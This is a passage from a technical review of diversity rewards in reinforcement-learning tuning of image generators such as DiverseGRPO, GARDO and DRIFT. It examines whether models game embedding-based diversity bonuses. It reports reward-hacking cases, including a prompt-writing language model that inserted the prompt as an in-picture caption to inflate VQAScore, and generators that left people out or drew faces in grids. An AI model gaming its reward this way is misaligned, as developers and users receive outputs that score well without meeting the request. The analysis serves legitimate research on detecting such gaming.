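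The measured gains are moderate. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned for PickScore, the average DreamSim distance rose 19 per cent, from 0.128 with plain GRPO to 0.152, while PickScore went from 0.881 to 0.884. The gain was 14 per cent both on Flux.1-dev, a larger open model, and with HPSv3 as the reward. The results don't include the untuned models' DreamSim distances, so it's unclear how much of the lost variety came back.

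Besides adding the bonus, DiverseGRPO penalises departures from the original model in the early denoising steps. The GRPO baseline had no such penalty, because Liu and colleagues found that a KL term slowed quality gains too much for a useful comparison. In their ablation, the early-step penalty alone raised diversity, and adding the bonus raised it considerably further.

Their other diversity measures compare the tuned model's images with the original model's. One is SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions in two pictures. It rose from 0.170 to 0.214 in the PickScore run on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the tuned images stayed closer to the originals. This is the nearest thing to a layout check in the experiments. But the early-step penalty directly pushes the tuned images to resemble the originals, and a picture can resemble its original without differing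 much from the other pictures in its set.

The best evidence of structural variety is a single case from training step 720, when the model produced a rare side view of an elephant. The image received a larger bonus because clustering separated it from the others, and the model kept producing such views later in training. The bonus therefore preserved a change of viewpoint, which an illustrator would want. The sample images also show more varied faces and poses than the baseline's. But Liu and colleagues list font colours among the features whose variety had collapsed in the baseline, so some of the recovered variety was in colour.

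### What the late denoising steps can still change

DiverseGRPO applies its penalty to the early denoising steps because, in the measurement described earlier, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the change in DreamSim diversity. The usual KL penalty divides by the variance of the noise at each step, which is largest early on, so the penalty is weakest when the layout forms. DiverseGRPO drops the division and penalizes only the first four steps, out of ten in training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and six on Flux.

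This should protect variety in composition, because it keeps the model close to its original behaviour while the composition takes shape. It also leaves the later steps free to change in any way that raises the reward, including by raising the diversity bonus.

By then the position and outline of the dog are mostly settled. The remaining steps can still change colour balance, surface texture, sharpness, the pattern of the fur and small objects in the background. These are largely the changes that count as superficial when someone wants different poses. They affect the bonus because the later steps account for the remaining third or so of the measured change. A much smaller change may be enough to earn a cluster bonus, which gives the full amount for any difference large enough to separate one picture from the others.

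Standard training doesn't concentrate the bonus on the early denoising steps either. Flow-GRPO gives every step the same share of credit for the final reward, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of GRPO methods. If an image earns a bonus for being different, the update reinforces the late steps that set its tint as strongly as the early steps that set its subject's pose.

The 66 per cent figure also describes ordinary sampling. A generator that had learned to create differences in the late steps could get more than a third of its diversity from them. Repeating the measurement before and after tuning would be an easy way to test this. An increase in the late steps' share would suggest that the bonus had moved variation into colour and texture.

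### GARDO and the nearest neighbour

He and colleagues avoid adding a bonus to the reward, partly so that they needn't choose a weight for it. They compute each image's advantage from the quality reward as usual. Then they measure dᵢ, the cosine distance from the image to its nearest neighbour in the group, using embeddings from DINOv3, a recent version of DINO. The adjusted advantage is

Aᵢ′ = Aᵢ × dᵢ if Aᵢ > 0, and Aᵢ otherwise

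Two identical pictures are each other's nearest neighbours at distance zero, so neither gets any reinforcement, however good it is. Using the nearest neighbour is stricter than using the average distance, which would still give some reinforcement to seven identical pictures in a group of eight because the eighth is different. For all 24 images in a group to do well, each must differ from every other. A generator could achieve this with 24 different poses, or by repeating a few poses and changing the setting each time.

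The adjustment shrinks the signal from most good images, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the signal from diverse, high-quality ones. In the original model, images of one prompt are about 0.22 apart on average, and nearest neighbours are closer than that. A good image at distance 0.2 from its nearest neighbour keeps only a fifth of its advantage, while a bad image keeps all of its negative advantage. Isolated good images gain relative weight only because their advantages shrink less than those of other good images.

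Weakening the pull toward the best images could also explain GARDO's results, because it might slow the collapse even if the program ignored distances. The ablation removes the multiplier entirely, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of using distances. A run that multiplied every positive advantage by the same constant could help separate them.

Applying the multiplier only to positive advantages stops a generator from earning credit for bad images, but it also excludes good kinds of variety that the reward model scores low. In the two-part model, a new dog lowers quality by 0.8, so an image with one would almost always fall below the group's mean and miss the multiplier. A new background lowers quality by 0.05, and ordinary differences between images would often leave it above the mean.

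In GARDO's main experiments, images could probably vary in structure with less loss of reward. The rewards were GenEval, which uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and a score for rendering text correctly. Neither depends directly on structural features such as a dog's breed or pose. However, all the images in a training group start from the same initial noise and differ only through the noise that the sampler adds along the way, which may reduce the structural differences that the diversity bonus can reward.

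He and colleagues evaluated diversity on 200 separate prompts with four images each, using the mean DINOv3 distance multiplied by 100:

| | GenEval run | Text run |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| GARDO without the diversity multiplier | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 25.0 | 21.6 |

The multiplier made a clear difference in the GenEval run without producing broken images. Adding it raised the score on HPSv3, which wasn't used in training, from 8.6 to 9.3. However, eight sharp pictures of one dog would also score well on HPSv3. The tuned model even scored higher on diversity than the original model. It could be producing new compositions, or it could have learned to make changes that DINOv3 registers strongly. DINOv3 was used both in training and to measure diversity, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

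The gain was smaller with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning algorithm. GARDO scored 14.6 there, compared with 13.9 for a run with an ordinary KL penalty and 21.8 for the original model.

He and colleagues also include a toy experiment in which a small network learns to place points in several high-reward regions. Only the full method reached the maximum reward and found every region, including one that the original network rarely visited. The test shows that the method can find rare options when distance captures the relevant differences, which it always does in this problem because points differ only in position.

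### DRIFT and the loss of scale

DRIFT's bonus starts from the average squared distance between an image's DreamSim embedding and those of the other images in its group:

d(xᵢ) = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} ‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖²

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), a later paper, derives nearly the same quantity in a different way. It starts with a diversity measure for the model's whole output distribution and calculates how much each image adds to it. The result is −z(x)·E[z(x′)], where z is the embedding scaled to length 1 and E[z(x′)] is the average embedding. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2z·z′, so DRIFT's bonus comes to twice this quantity once the program subtracts the group mean. The bonus is therefore larger when an image's embedding points away from the group's average, whichever property of the image causes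 this.

DRIFT also differs in limiting its diversity bonus to a range from 0 to 1, because Liu and colleagues warn that the model "may over-exploit the diversity bonus at the expense of the primary objective". The average squared distance was 0.75 in the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.38 after plain GRPO, so the cap mostly affects unusually distant images, and a new background would rarely reach it. In the paper's tests, diversity fell quickly under much lower caps, because many images hit the limit early in training and the bonus stopped distinguishing between them.

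The other step matters more for superficial variation. DRIFT computes a separate advantage for diversity, by subtracting the group's mean bonus and dividing by its standard deviation, and then adds the two advantages:

A_total = A_quality + λ × A_diversity

Standardisation keeps the weight λ meaningful when quality scores drift during training, but it also removes the absolute size of the differences. In the two-part model, if three pictures in a group are nearly identical and the fourth has a new background, the fourth has an average distance of 0.3 and the others have 0.1. If the fourth has a new dog instead, the distances are 0.7 and 0.23. After standardisation, the fourth picture's diversity advantage is 1.73 in both cases. It would also be 1.73 if a faint tint gave the picture an average distance of only 0.01.

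Suppose that the three similar pictures have quality scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, that the fourth would have scored 0.8 without its change, and that λ is 0.5, as in DRIFT's experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Fourth picture | Distance | Quality | Quality advantage | Diversity advantage × 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dog, faint tint | 0.01 | 0.79 | −0.11 | +0.87 | +0.76 |
| Same dog, new background | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.51 | +0.87 | +0.36 |
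| New dog | 0.7 | 0.00 | −1.70 | +0.87 | −0.83 |

The update reinforces the tint most strongly, although the tint adds almost no distance. The encoder assigns a larger distance to a new dog, but this has no effect on the comparison.

The size of a change does have an effect when large and small changes compete within one group. If one picture has a new dog and another has a tint, the new dog gets most of the diversity advantage. Later, when large differences have become rare, small ones get the full weight that large ones had. He et al. describe a similar problem with quality rewards. When the images in a group have almost equal scores, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. They found that removing the division reduced reward hacking and, with plain GRPO on the text task, raised diversity from 18.2 to 19.4. DRIFT applies the same division to its diversity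 bonus.

### Does the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

DRIFT comes with a theorem that would remove much of this concern. Liu and colleagues claim that the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus. They follow a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell about potential-based reward shaping.

The original idea is to assign every state a number, called its potential, and to reward the learner according to each change in potential. A robot might gain a point for each metre it moves toward a door and lose a point for each metre it moves away. Walking in circles then earns no net points, and the best route to the door doesn't change.

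DRIFT uses diversity d as the potential. In moving from state s to state s′, the model receives γd(s′) − d(s), where γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. When the program adds these payments over the whole denoising process, the intermediate terms cancel:

total payment = γᵀ·d(x₀) − d(x_T)

Here T is the number of steps, x_T is the starting noise and x₀ is the finished image. Liu and colleagues take the diversity of the starting noise to be zero, which leaves γᵀ·d(x₀). When γ = 1, this equals the diversity of the finished image.

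The shaped reward is therefore quality plus λ times final diversity. This is an ordinary diversity bonus, which changes the best policy. In the two-part model, the best policy draws identical pictures without the bonus and the same dog on many backgrounds at λ = 0.5.

The proof goes wrong at the last denoising step. It uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. It then proposes that the shaped problem has the same action values as the original, minus λd(s). For the step from the last noisy image x₁ to the finished image x₀, the proposed value is

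r(x₀) − λd(x₁)

No further action follows a finished image, so the true value of this step in the shaped problem is just the reward it pays:

r(x₀) + λ(γd(x₀) − d(x₁))

The two differ by λγd(x₀), so they agree only if d(x₀) = 0. The theorem therefore requires the potential to be zero at the finished image, a condition missing from the proof. DRIFT can't adopt this condition, because its diversity bonus would then total zero.

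A smaller gap is that the theorem treats d as a property of a single state, but an image's diversity depends on the other images in its group. Treating the whole group as one state would fix that but leave the problem at the last step. The theorem also covers the raw bonus, while the training program caps and standardises it.

Without a bonus or a KL penalty, the best policy is the collapsed one described earlier, which produces a single image. If the theorem held, that policy would still be optimal with the bonus. DRIFT can oppose collapse at the optimum only because the theorem fails and its bonus changes which policy is optimal. But the theorem then gives no guarantee that the change is one users want.

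### Trained and held-out metrics

DRIFT is the most informative of the three experiments because Liu and colleagues measured diversity with metrics that training didn't directly reward. Such held-out metrics can expose gaming, since they should rise less than DreamSim if a generator has learned changes that DreamSim happens to weigh heavily.

Besides DreamSim distance, they report the Vendi Score, the same average squared distance computed with CLIP embeddings, and generalised recall. Recall is roughly the proportion of the original model's images that have a close match among the tuned model's images, and it is 1 for the original model by construction.

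Plain GRPO lowered all four measures. A simple way to compare them is to ask what share of the loss DRIFT recovered:

recovery = (DRIFT − GRPO) / (original − GRPO)

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on PickScore, DreamSim distance was 0.748 in the original model, 0.380 after GRPO and 0.570 after DRIFT. DRIFT therefore recovered about 52 per cent of the loss. The same calculation gives 20 per cent for CLIP, 19 per cent for the Vendi Score and 12 per cent for recall.

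DRIFT has two other components, selective sampling and noise added to the prompt embeddings, but these figures seem to reflect only the diversity bonus. The row labelled DRIFT in the main results improves on GRPO by exactly the percentages listed in the ablation for the bonus alone, on all four diversity measures and on the quality reward.

This pattern is what one would expect if the generator had partly gamed DreamSim, and a comparison with the KL penalty also suggests this. On the same generator and reward, GRPO with a KL penalty recovered 10 per cent of the DreamSim loss, none of the CLIP loss, 16 per cent of the Vendi loss and 12 per cent of the recall loss. DRIFT recovered five times as much of the loss on DreamSim, the metric it trained on, but scarcely more on recall and Vendi. The comparison may understate DRIFT's benefit, because its normalised quality reward was 0.92, against 0.55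 for the penalised run, and a model tuned that much further would normally have lost more variety.

The pattern is much less regular across the other experiments. Liu and colleagues tested two generators with two rewards, first on 40 prompts and then on larger sets.

| Generator and reward | Prompts | DreamSim | CLIP | Vendi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 40 | 52% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
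| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 40 | 46% | 21% | 13% | 12% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 40 | 34% | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 40 | 23% | 24% | 13% | 2% |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 100 | 63% | 43% | 25% | 15% |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 100 | 66% | 42% | 39% | 26% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 200 | 34% | 28% | 30% | 11% |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 200 | 31% | 52% | 17% | 4% |

DreamSim and CLIP give the cleanest comparison because only the encoder in the formula differs. DreamSim is far ahead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 prompts, but its lead narrows on the larger prompt set and disappears or reverses on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with HPSv2. This last result would be surprising if the bonus reliably trained generators to exploit DreamSim, though gaming might depend on the generator and the prompts. Training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used the names of 45 common animals, while training on 3.5 used more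 complex scenes, and a one-word prompt leaves much more room to change the setting.

Part of the gap may also have a cause other than training on DreamSim. Liu and colleagues ran GARDO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore too, and it recovered 21 per cent of the DreamSim loss but only 10 per cent of the CLIP loss. GARDO's training never used DreamSim, so a two-to-one gap can arise without it. DRIFT's ratio in the same experiment was about two and a half to one. GARDO is an imperfect control, because DreamSim contains DINO embeddings and GARDO trained on their successor, but the result suggests that DreamSim scores change more than CLIP scores when variety returns.

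The ablation adds some evidence on the other side. The bonus alone raised DreamSim distance, the metric used in training, by 50 per cent and CLIP distance, the held-out metric, by 29 per cent. Adding selective sampling and prompt noise increased these gains to 84 and 87 per cent. Neither of those components rewards the model for distance, and together they raised CLIP distance more than DreamSim distance. The gains from the bonus therefore seem more specific to DreamSim than the gains from the rest of the method. However, the bonus alone also raised recall by 49 per cent, and the other components added almost nothing to that.

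The held-out metrics also have weaknesses. CLIP is one of the networks inside DreamSim, so a superficial change that raises diversity as measured by DreamSim may also raise it as measured by CLIP, and agreement between them is weak evidence of real variety. Recall falls if tuning gives every picture the glossy look that a reward model prefers, even when the poses remain varied. The Vendi Score pools images from different prompts, so it can fall because pictures of dogs and cats have come to share a style. Also, 20 per cent of the loss in Vendi Score doesn't represent the same amount of variety as 20 per cent of the loss in CLIP diversity.

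Because of those weaknesses, any one disagreement between metrics is weak evidence. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with HPSv2, for example, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi Score than plain GRPO on 200 prompts but a 7 per cent lower one on 40 prompts. Its DreamSim distance on the 40 prompts was 5 per cent higher, so that result alone looks like a trained metric rising at the expense of a held-out one.

DreamSim's lead over CLIP on Stable Diffusion 1.5 could also come from real variation, such as new poses. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and a caption such as "a photo of a dog" fits a sitting dog and a running dog equally well. If DRIFT had produced new poses, CLIP might have missed many of them. CLIP should detect new settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, because captions often mention them. If so, a large gap between the two metrics would be evidence against a simple swap of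 backgrounds, but it could still come from changes in texture or lighting.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues write that DRIFT's gains are "not limited to superficial texture or color changes" and reflect structural and compositional variation. They support this with sample images in which the baselines repeat breeds, poses and backgrounds and DRIFT varies them. If the samples are typical, DRIFT's gains were not merely superficial. But the appendix includes no count of poses, breeds or viewpoints, and at least one comparison uses ten selected samples per method. The samples also can't show how much each property contributed to the rise in DreamSim distance, since a set with a few new poses could still get most of its score from varied backgrounds.

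The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are consistent with either a modest amount of gaming or a real gain in diversity that shows up unequally across the four metrics. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by labelling pose, breed, framing, background and colour in images from the original model, plain GRPO and DRIFT. This would take fairly few resources, since the code is public and the experiments ran on two consumer graphics cards.

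### Newer runs

*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) makes images more diverse across several datasets and reward settings while keeping them faithful to the request. Like *T-DIG*, it trains a language model that writes prompts, so it offers no direct evidence about what a tuned image generator learns to vary.

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) changes what the reward measures. It tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and scores each group of candidate images separately on several axes. This makes it harder for the model to substitute one kind of variation for another, because varied backgrounds can't make up for a lack of variation on an axis that has its own score. The method protects only the axes that its designers chose.

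*DivRL* (2026) comes closest to rewarding structural variety directly. It addresses subject-driven generation, in which the user supplies a subject and wants new pictures of it. One reward measures whether the subject keeps its identity, another measures structural diversity, and a two-stage training process combines them. Both rewards rely on self-similarity. Such measures generally describe an image by which of its parts resemble one another, so tinting the whole picture should barely affect them. A new background could still affect them, because it changes how the area around the subject relates to the subject.

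## Observed cases of a diversity reward being exploited

Gaming is only one possible explanation for the gaps between metrics in the training experiments, but a few research groups have observed exploits in their models' outputs. In the best-documented cases, models abandoned the prompt or left people out of a scene. None of these cases shows a tuned image generator keeping one composition and earning its bonus by varying colours or backgrounds, although some T-DIG users have complained of something close to this.

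### T-DIG tunes the prompts

Khanuja and colleagues built T-DIG, the prompt-writing system described earlier, for people who want a particular kind of variety. A user types a prompt, looks at some ordinary samples and writes down what should vary, such as a musician's clothing. The language model turns this request into K prompts, and the generator draws one picture from each. Training changes only the language model, so any exploit has to work through the wording of the prompts.

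The similarity measure behind the diversity reward is called TPIPS. If the request is for different clothing, two pictures should count as similar when the clothes match, even if the streets behind them differ. The program rescales the Vendi Score (VS) of the K pictures as follows:

D = (VS − 1) / (K − 1)

With four pictures, D is 0 if they all match on the requested property and 1 if they have nothing in common on it. Khanuja and colleagues trained several versions with the generator FLUX.2 [klein], adding one penalty at a time:

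| Reward | D | VQAScore | HPSv3 | Words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Diversity alone | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| + alignment penalty | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
| + length penalty | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| + preference penalty | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

With diversity as the only reward, the average set went from 2.0 to about 2.85 effective images. The images largely stopped matching the prompt, and their HPSv3 and VQAScore results fell sharply. Superficial variation would have left VQAScore almost unchanged, so the images must have lost content the prompt asked for.

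The alignment penalty applies when a picture's VQAScore is below the average for ordinary samples of the same prompt. It has a weight of 2, so the earlier fall in alignment would reduce the reward by roughly 1.3, far more than the 0.28 gained in diversity. The penalty restored alignment, but the prompts grew to an average of 123 words and introduced unrequested changes.

This is the part of the ablation closest to superficial variation, since a picture can gain new props and scenery and still match the original prompt. But the extra words don't seem to have increased diversity much, because it rose slightly, from 0.458 to 0.475, when a length penalty cut the prompts to 34 words. The unrequested changes look more like a side effect that the reward didn't discourage than a way of raising the score.

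The language model then found a way around the alignment penalty. It sometimes wrote prompts that called for the original prompt to appear as a caption inside the picture, which inflates VQAScore whether or not the rest of the picture improves. This exploits the alignment penalty rather than the diversity measure. The averages don't show how common it was, because VQAScore was slightly lower at this stage than before.

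HPSv3 scores fell, so Khanuja and colleagues added a penalty for scoring below ordinary samples on that measure. A shortfall of one point lowers the reward by 0.05, more than twice the 0.021 of diversity lost in the final version. They call the full reward robust, but they also report, without giving figures, that further training led to more reward hacking, with extra people and too much detail in the pictures. Extra people change a scene's content, but excess detail could be superficial, depending on where it appears.

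The instructions to the language model suggest that its designers were also worried about superficial variation. For cases where a user asks for variety without naming a property, the instructions include a warning against prompts that differ only in the time of day, "because it looks like an answer". The version that edits existing pictures has a similar warning about lighting. The warnings don't show how often this problem occurred.

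### CADS and variety that misses the request

T-DIG's evaluation includes a second diversity method, CADS, which involves no training. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding while the generator is sampling and gradually reduces the noise, so that each picture follows a slightly different version of the prompt. CADS doesn't know what the user wants to vary. Khanuja and colleagues compared the methods on 405 requests from real users, roughly 100 for each of four generators. These are the results for one generator, Qwen-Image, with all three diversity measures rescaled in the same way as D:

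| Method | DreamSim | DINO | Requested property | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.124 | 0.889 |
| CADS | 0.540 | 0.502 | 0.293 | 0.808 |
| T-DIG, untrained | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.268 | about 0.86 |
| T-DIG, trained | 0.452 | 0.542 | 0.379 | about 0.86 |

On both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, CADS beat trained T-DIG on DreamSim but lost to it on the property that the user had asked to vary. On FLUX.2 [klein], T-DIG was ahead on both measures. DiverseGRPO and DRIFT use DreamSim for their bonuses, so a similar bonus could favour the CADS sets even when users would prefer the T-DIG sets.

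Trained T-DIG had an advantage in this comparison because its training reward was also the measure for the requested property. Comparing CADS with untrained T-DIG is fairer. CADS scored 80 per cent higher on DreamSim but only 9 per cent higher on the requested property, so most of its additional DreamSim diversity had little to do with the request.

That doesn't make the extra diversity superficial. The user might have asked for different clothing and received different poses. Some of it also came with weaker adherence to the prompt, since CADS lowered VQAScore by 0.08 and HPSv3 by 24 per cent on Qwen-Image. CADS also started each picture from its own noise, while T-DIG used the same noise for a whole set, which probably held down T-DIG's DreamSim score.

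CADS is not a case of gaming either, because nobody trained it to raise DreamSim. The comparison shows that a general diversity score can rise a lot without users getting much more of what they asked for. A model trained on such a score could exploit that gap.

### What people said about the sets

Because T-DIG trained on TPIPS, the human ratings are the best independent check on its results. Three people rated each pair of image sets, one from T-DIG and one from another method, and saw the prompt and the requested property alongside them. They scored each set from 1 to 10 for how much that property varied, and separately for how well the pictures matched the prompt. T-DIG ran at half strength, its default setting.

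Raters found the T-DIG set more varied in 64 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the generator and the competing method. Against CADS, T-DIG was both more varied and at least as faithful to the prompt in 61 to 81 per cent of cases. The average scores for variety were:

| Method | Average variety score, range across generators |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.4 to 3.9 |
| CADS | 3.9 to 5.1 |
| T-DIG, untrained | 5.6 to 6.9 |
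| T-DIG, trained | 7.4 to 8.3 |

CADS and untrained T-DIG had similar TPIPS scores, but the raters clearly preferred untrained T-DIG, so the TPIPS score for CADS was, if anything, too high. The raters judged only the requested property, so their scores don't measure how varied the sets looked overall. They also saw every competing set next to one from trained T-DIG, which may have lowered the competing sets' scores.

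Participants rated the variety of the pictures T-DIG made for their own requests 3.95 out of 5 on average. Their complaints come closest to an observed case of superficial variation. One participant wanted different styles of yukata, a light summer kimono, and said the results were "only varied with colors but still very similar in style". Another got different cookies in different kitchens, all from much the same camera position. Someone who wanted birds flapping or flying found that the poses didn't change.

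Khanuja and colleagues list camera angle, framing and distance as the most frequent failure. This fits the idea that clothing and scenery are easy to vary while composition is hard, but the reward may not be the cause. They suspect that the generators don't respond well to written camera instructions. Starting every picture in a set from the same noise could also keep the composition the same, since the early denoising steps largely determine it. The comments are individual remarks about particular sets, so they don't show whether training made the problem better or worse.

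### A tuned generator that left people out

The case closest in method to a diversity bonus comes from Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*. They used GRPO to tune the weights of two generators that tended to give several people in a group scene the same face. Their system, DisCo, finds the faces in a picture and passes each one through ArcFace, a face-recognition encoder. The reward for a picture with at least two faces is

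1 − (the highest similarity between any two of its faces)

A picture with fewer than two faces gets 0.5. Another term rewards a picture whose faces make the whole group of pictures more varied. Borse and colleagues added the parts of the reward one by one while tuning a generator called FLUX.1-Krea:

| Reward | Right number of people | No repeated face in the picture | Distinct faces across all pictures |
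|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6% | 45.8% | 50.6% |
| Variety within pictures | 66.2% | 78.6% | 50.8% |
| + variety across pictures | 67.3% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
| + correct head count | 81.1% | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| + HPSv3 | 79.2% | 82.6% | 73.7% |

(The last column is the number of distinct faces as a share of the number of people requested.)

With only the first term, many more pictures had no repeated face, but fewer had the right number of people. In one example, a prompt for seven people produced five. Leaving people out can raise the reward because the formula depends on the most similar pair of faces. Seven faces form 21 pairs and five form only 10, so a smaller group has fewer chances of containing a close match. Drawing only one person can also raise the reward, since two faces with a similarity of 0.9 receive only 0.1.

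Leaving people out explains only part of the improvement, because the generator also learned to draw different faces. Accuracy on the number of people fell by about 7 points, while the share of pictures without a repeated face rose by 33. That share rose further when the reward also required the right number of people.

The last column shows another problem: the number of distinct faces across all the pictures barely changed, even though repeated faces within a picture became much rarer. Borse and colleagues conclude that the duplicates now appeared in different pictures instead of the same one. They call this a collapse in overall variety, but 50.6 and 50.8 per cent are practically the same, so it is more accurate to say that variety did not improve. This is closer to superficial variation than the missing people are, because the score rose without widening the range of faces.

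Once the reward required the right number of people, the generator sometimes arranged the faces in an unnatural grid. Borse and colleagues added HPSv3 to the reward to discourage this. The average score on HPSv2, which they used only for evaluation, was 31.2 for the original model and 31.9 for the version that produced grids, so developers who relied on that average could have missed an exploit that was obvious in the pictures.

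DisCo shows that training a generator's weights on a reward based on embedding distances can make the generator exploit that reward. It can't show whether the generator would have varied backgrounds if that had raised the reward, because ArcFace processes only the cropped faces. Training did increase variety in some properties that the reward didn't measure. After the full training of another generator, Flux-Dev, the average similarity of people's clothing fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and their body types became more varied.

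### Colour and brightness

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* shows that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can be tuned to vary colour across a set of pictures, even though it draws each one without seeing the others. The reward divides the pixels of each picture among seven colour categories, such as red, cool and dark grey. It then takes the best score in the set for each category and adds these scores together. The first red picture in a set therefore adds much more to the reward than a second green one.

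The evaluation used prompts held out from training, with 12 pictures for each. Average coverage of the seven colours rose from 0.236 to 0.370, while tuning that scored each picture separately left it at 0.227. The generator can learn to spread its pictures over different colours when a set-level reward encourages it. This isn't gaming, because colour was the stated goal, and the result doesn't show whether the compositions changed as well. But it removes one reason to doubt that a general diversity bonus could lead to the same behaviour.

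An older case shows brightness being exploited by accident. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *PD-GAN*, worked on filling holes in photographs with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. This is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. To get several different fillings for one hole, they first tried an existing diversity term:

L = |z₁ − z₂| / (|I₁ − I₂| + ε)

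Here z₁ and z₂ are two random inputs, I₁ and I₂ are the pictures generated from them, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Minimizing L means making the two pictures differ as much as possible, pixel by pixel. An all-black picture and an all-white one differ as much as possible on this measure, and Liu and colleagues report that training pushed the results toward all black or all white. Training also changed parts of the photograph outside the hole.

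They give no figures for how often this happened. They say they avoided the black and white solutions by measuring distance inside an image-recognition network, and only within the hole. This is the clearest example of training changing a generator's own weights so that it used a change in tone to increase measured diversity. But it isn't superficial variation in the sense meant here, because the pictures were ruined, whereas the eight dogs with different backgrounds would all look fine.

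Diversity terms don't always have this effect on GANs. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) added one to several existing models and reported more variety without loss of image quality. It measured variety with perceptual distances, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from colour or lighting.

### Rewording in language models

In text, rewording the same idea is the equivalent of changing an image's background. For *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary GRPO, without a diversity reward. Its number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31, but the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 91.7 to 94.6 per cent. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the model had become more diverse.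 This isn't gaming, because the training didn't reward varied wording.

Li and colleagues' own method, Darling, rewards differences in meaning, as judged by a classifier trained on human labels. It raised the number of distinct answers to 4.26, so most of the benefit seems real. In one less clear-cut example, the original model was asked four times for a single shop that sells leather wallets and answered "Amazon" every time. The tuned model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, with different reasons the second time. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, and they note the same pattern when the model repeats a random number or an animal. For someone who wanted four shops, though, the second Bellroy is a repeat with a different explanation, and the prompt stated that no explanation was needed.

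*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) rewarded language models in conversation for moving away in meaning from their recent messages, the start of the conversation and one another. Diversity jumped early on, but there was no clear evidence that it kept growing within a conversation. One possible reason is that models that leave the opening topic once keep earning part of the reward as long as they don't return to it. The models' vocabulary changed markedly at the same time, but the experiment doesn't show that rewording caused the jump.

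## Encoder tests of what embedding distances register as different

The two-part model used invented weights for the subject and the background. Researchers could find the real weights by changing one property of a picture and measuring how far its embedding moves. Many of the relevant experiments instead measure how often a classifier's answer changes. This is a looser measure because the answer changes only when the picture crosses a boundary between categories, which can happen after a small movement and fail to happen after a large one.

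### Texture and background in image classifiers

Inception's developers trained it to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four networks trained this way, including GoogLeNet, the first version of Inception. They used style transfer, which applies the texture of one picture to another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 per cent for people, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet and 22.1 per cent for another network, ResNet-50.

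Colour mattered much less. The networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones, but did far worse than people on black silhouettes. If Inception distances follow the same pattern, a new fur texture would add more distance than a new tint. This is a guess, because Geirhos and colleagues measured how the networks classified images, not the distances between embeddings, and diversity scores usually use Inception-v3, a later version than the one they tested.

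Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a similar test on backgrounds by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. For networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Carefully chosen backgrounds had a larger effect, and for 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made a classifier name the background's class instead. These worst cases are relevant to a diversity bonus because training searches for whatever raises the reward.

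Both groups reduced the reliance on textures or backgrounds by changing the training pictures. After training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, ResNet-50 classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. Training on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs. In principle, a developer could therefore train the encoder used for a diversity bonus to ignore textures or backgrounds.

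Newer networks still depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that varied in how closely they were related to the object. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP. They also used DINOv2 features as one way to rank how related the backgrounds were, but that doesn't test how DINOv2 itself responds to a new background.

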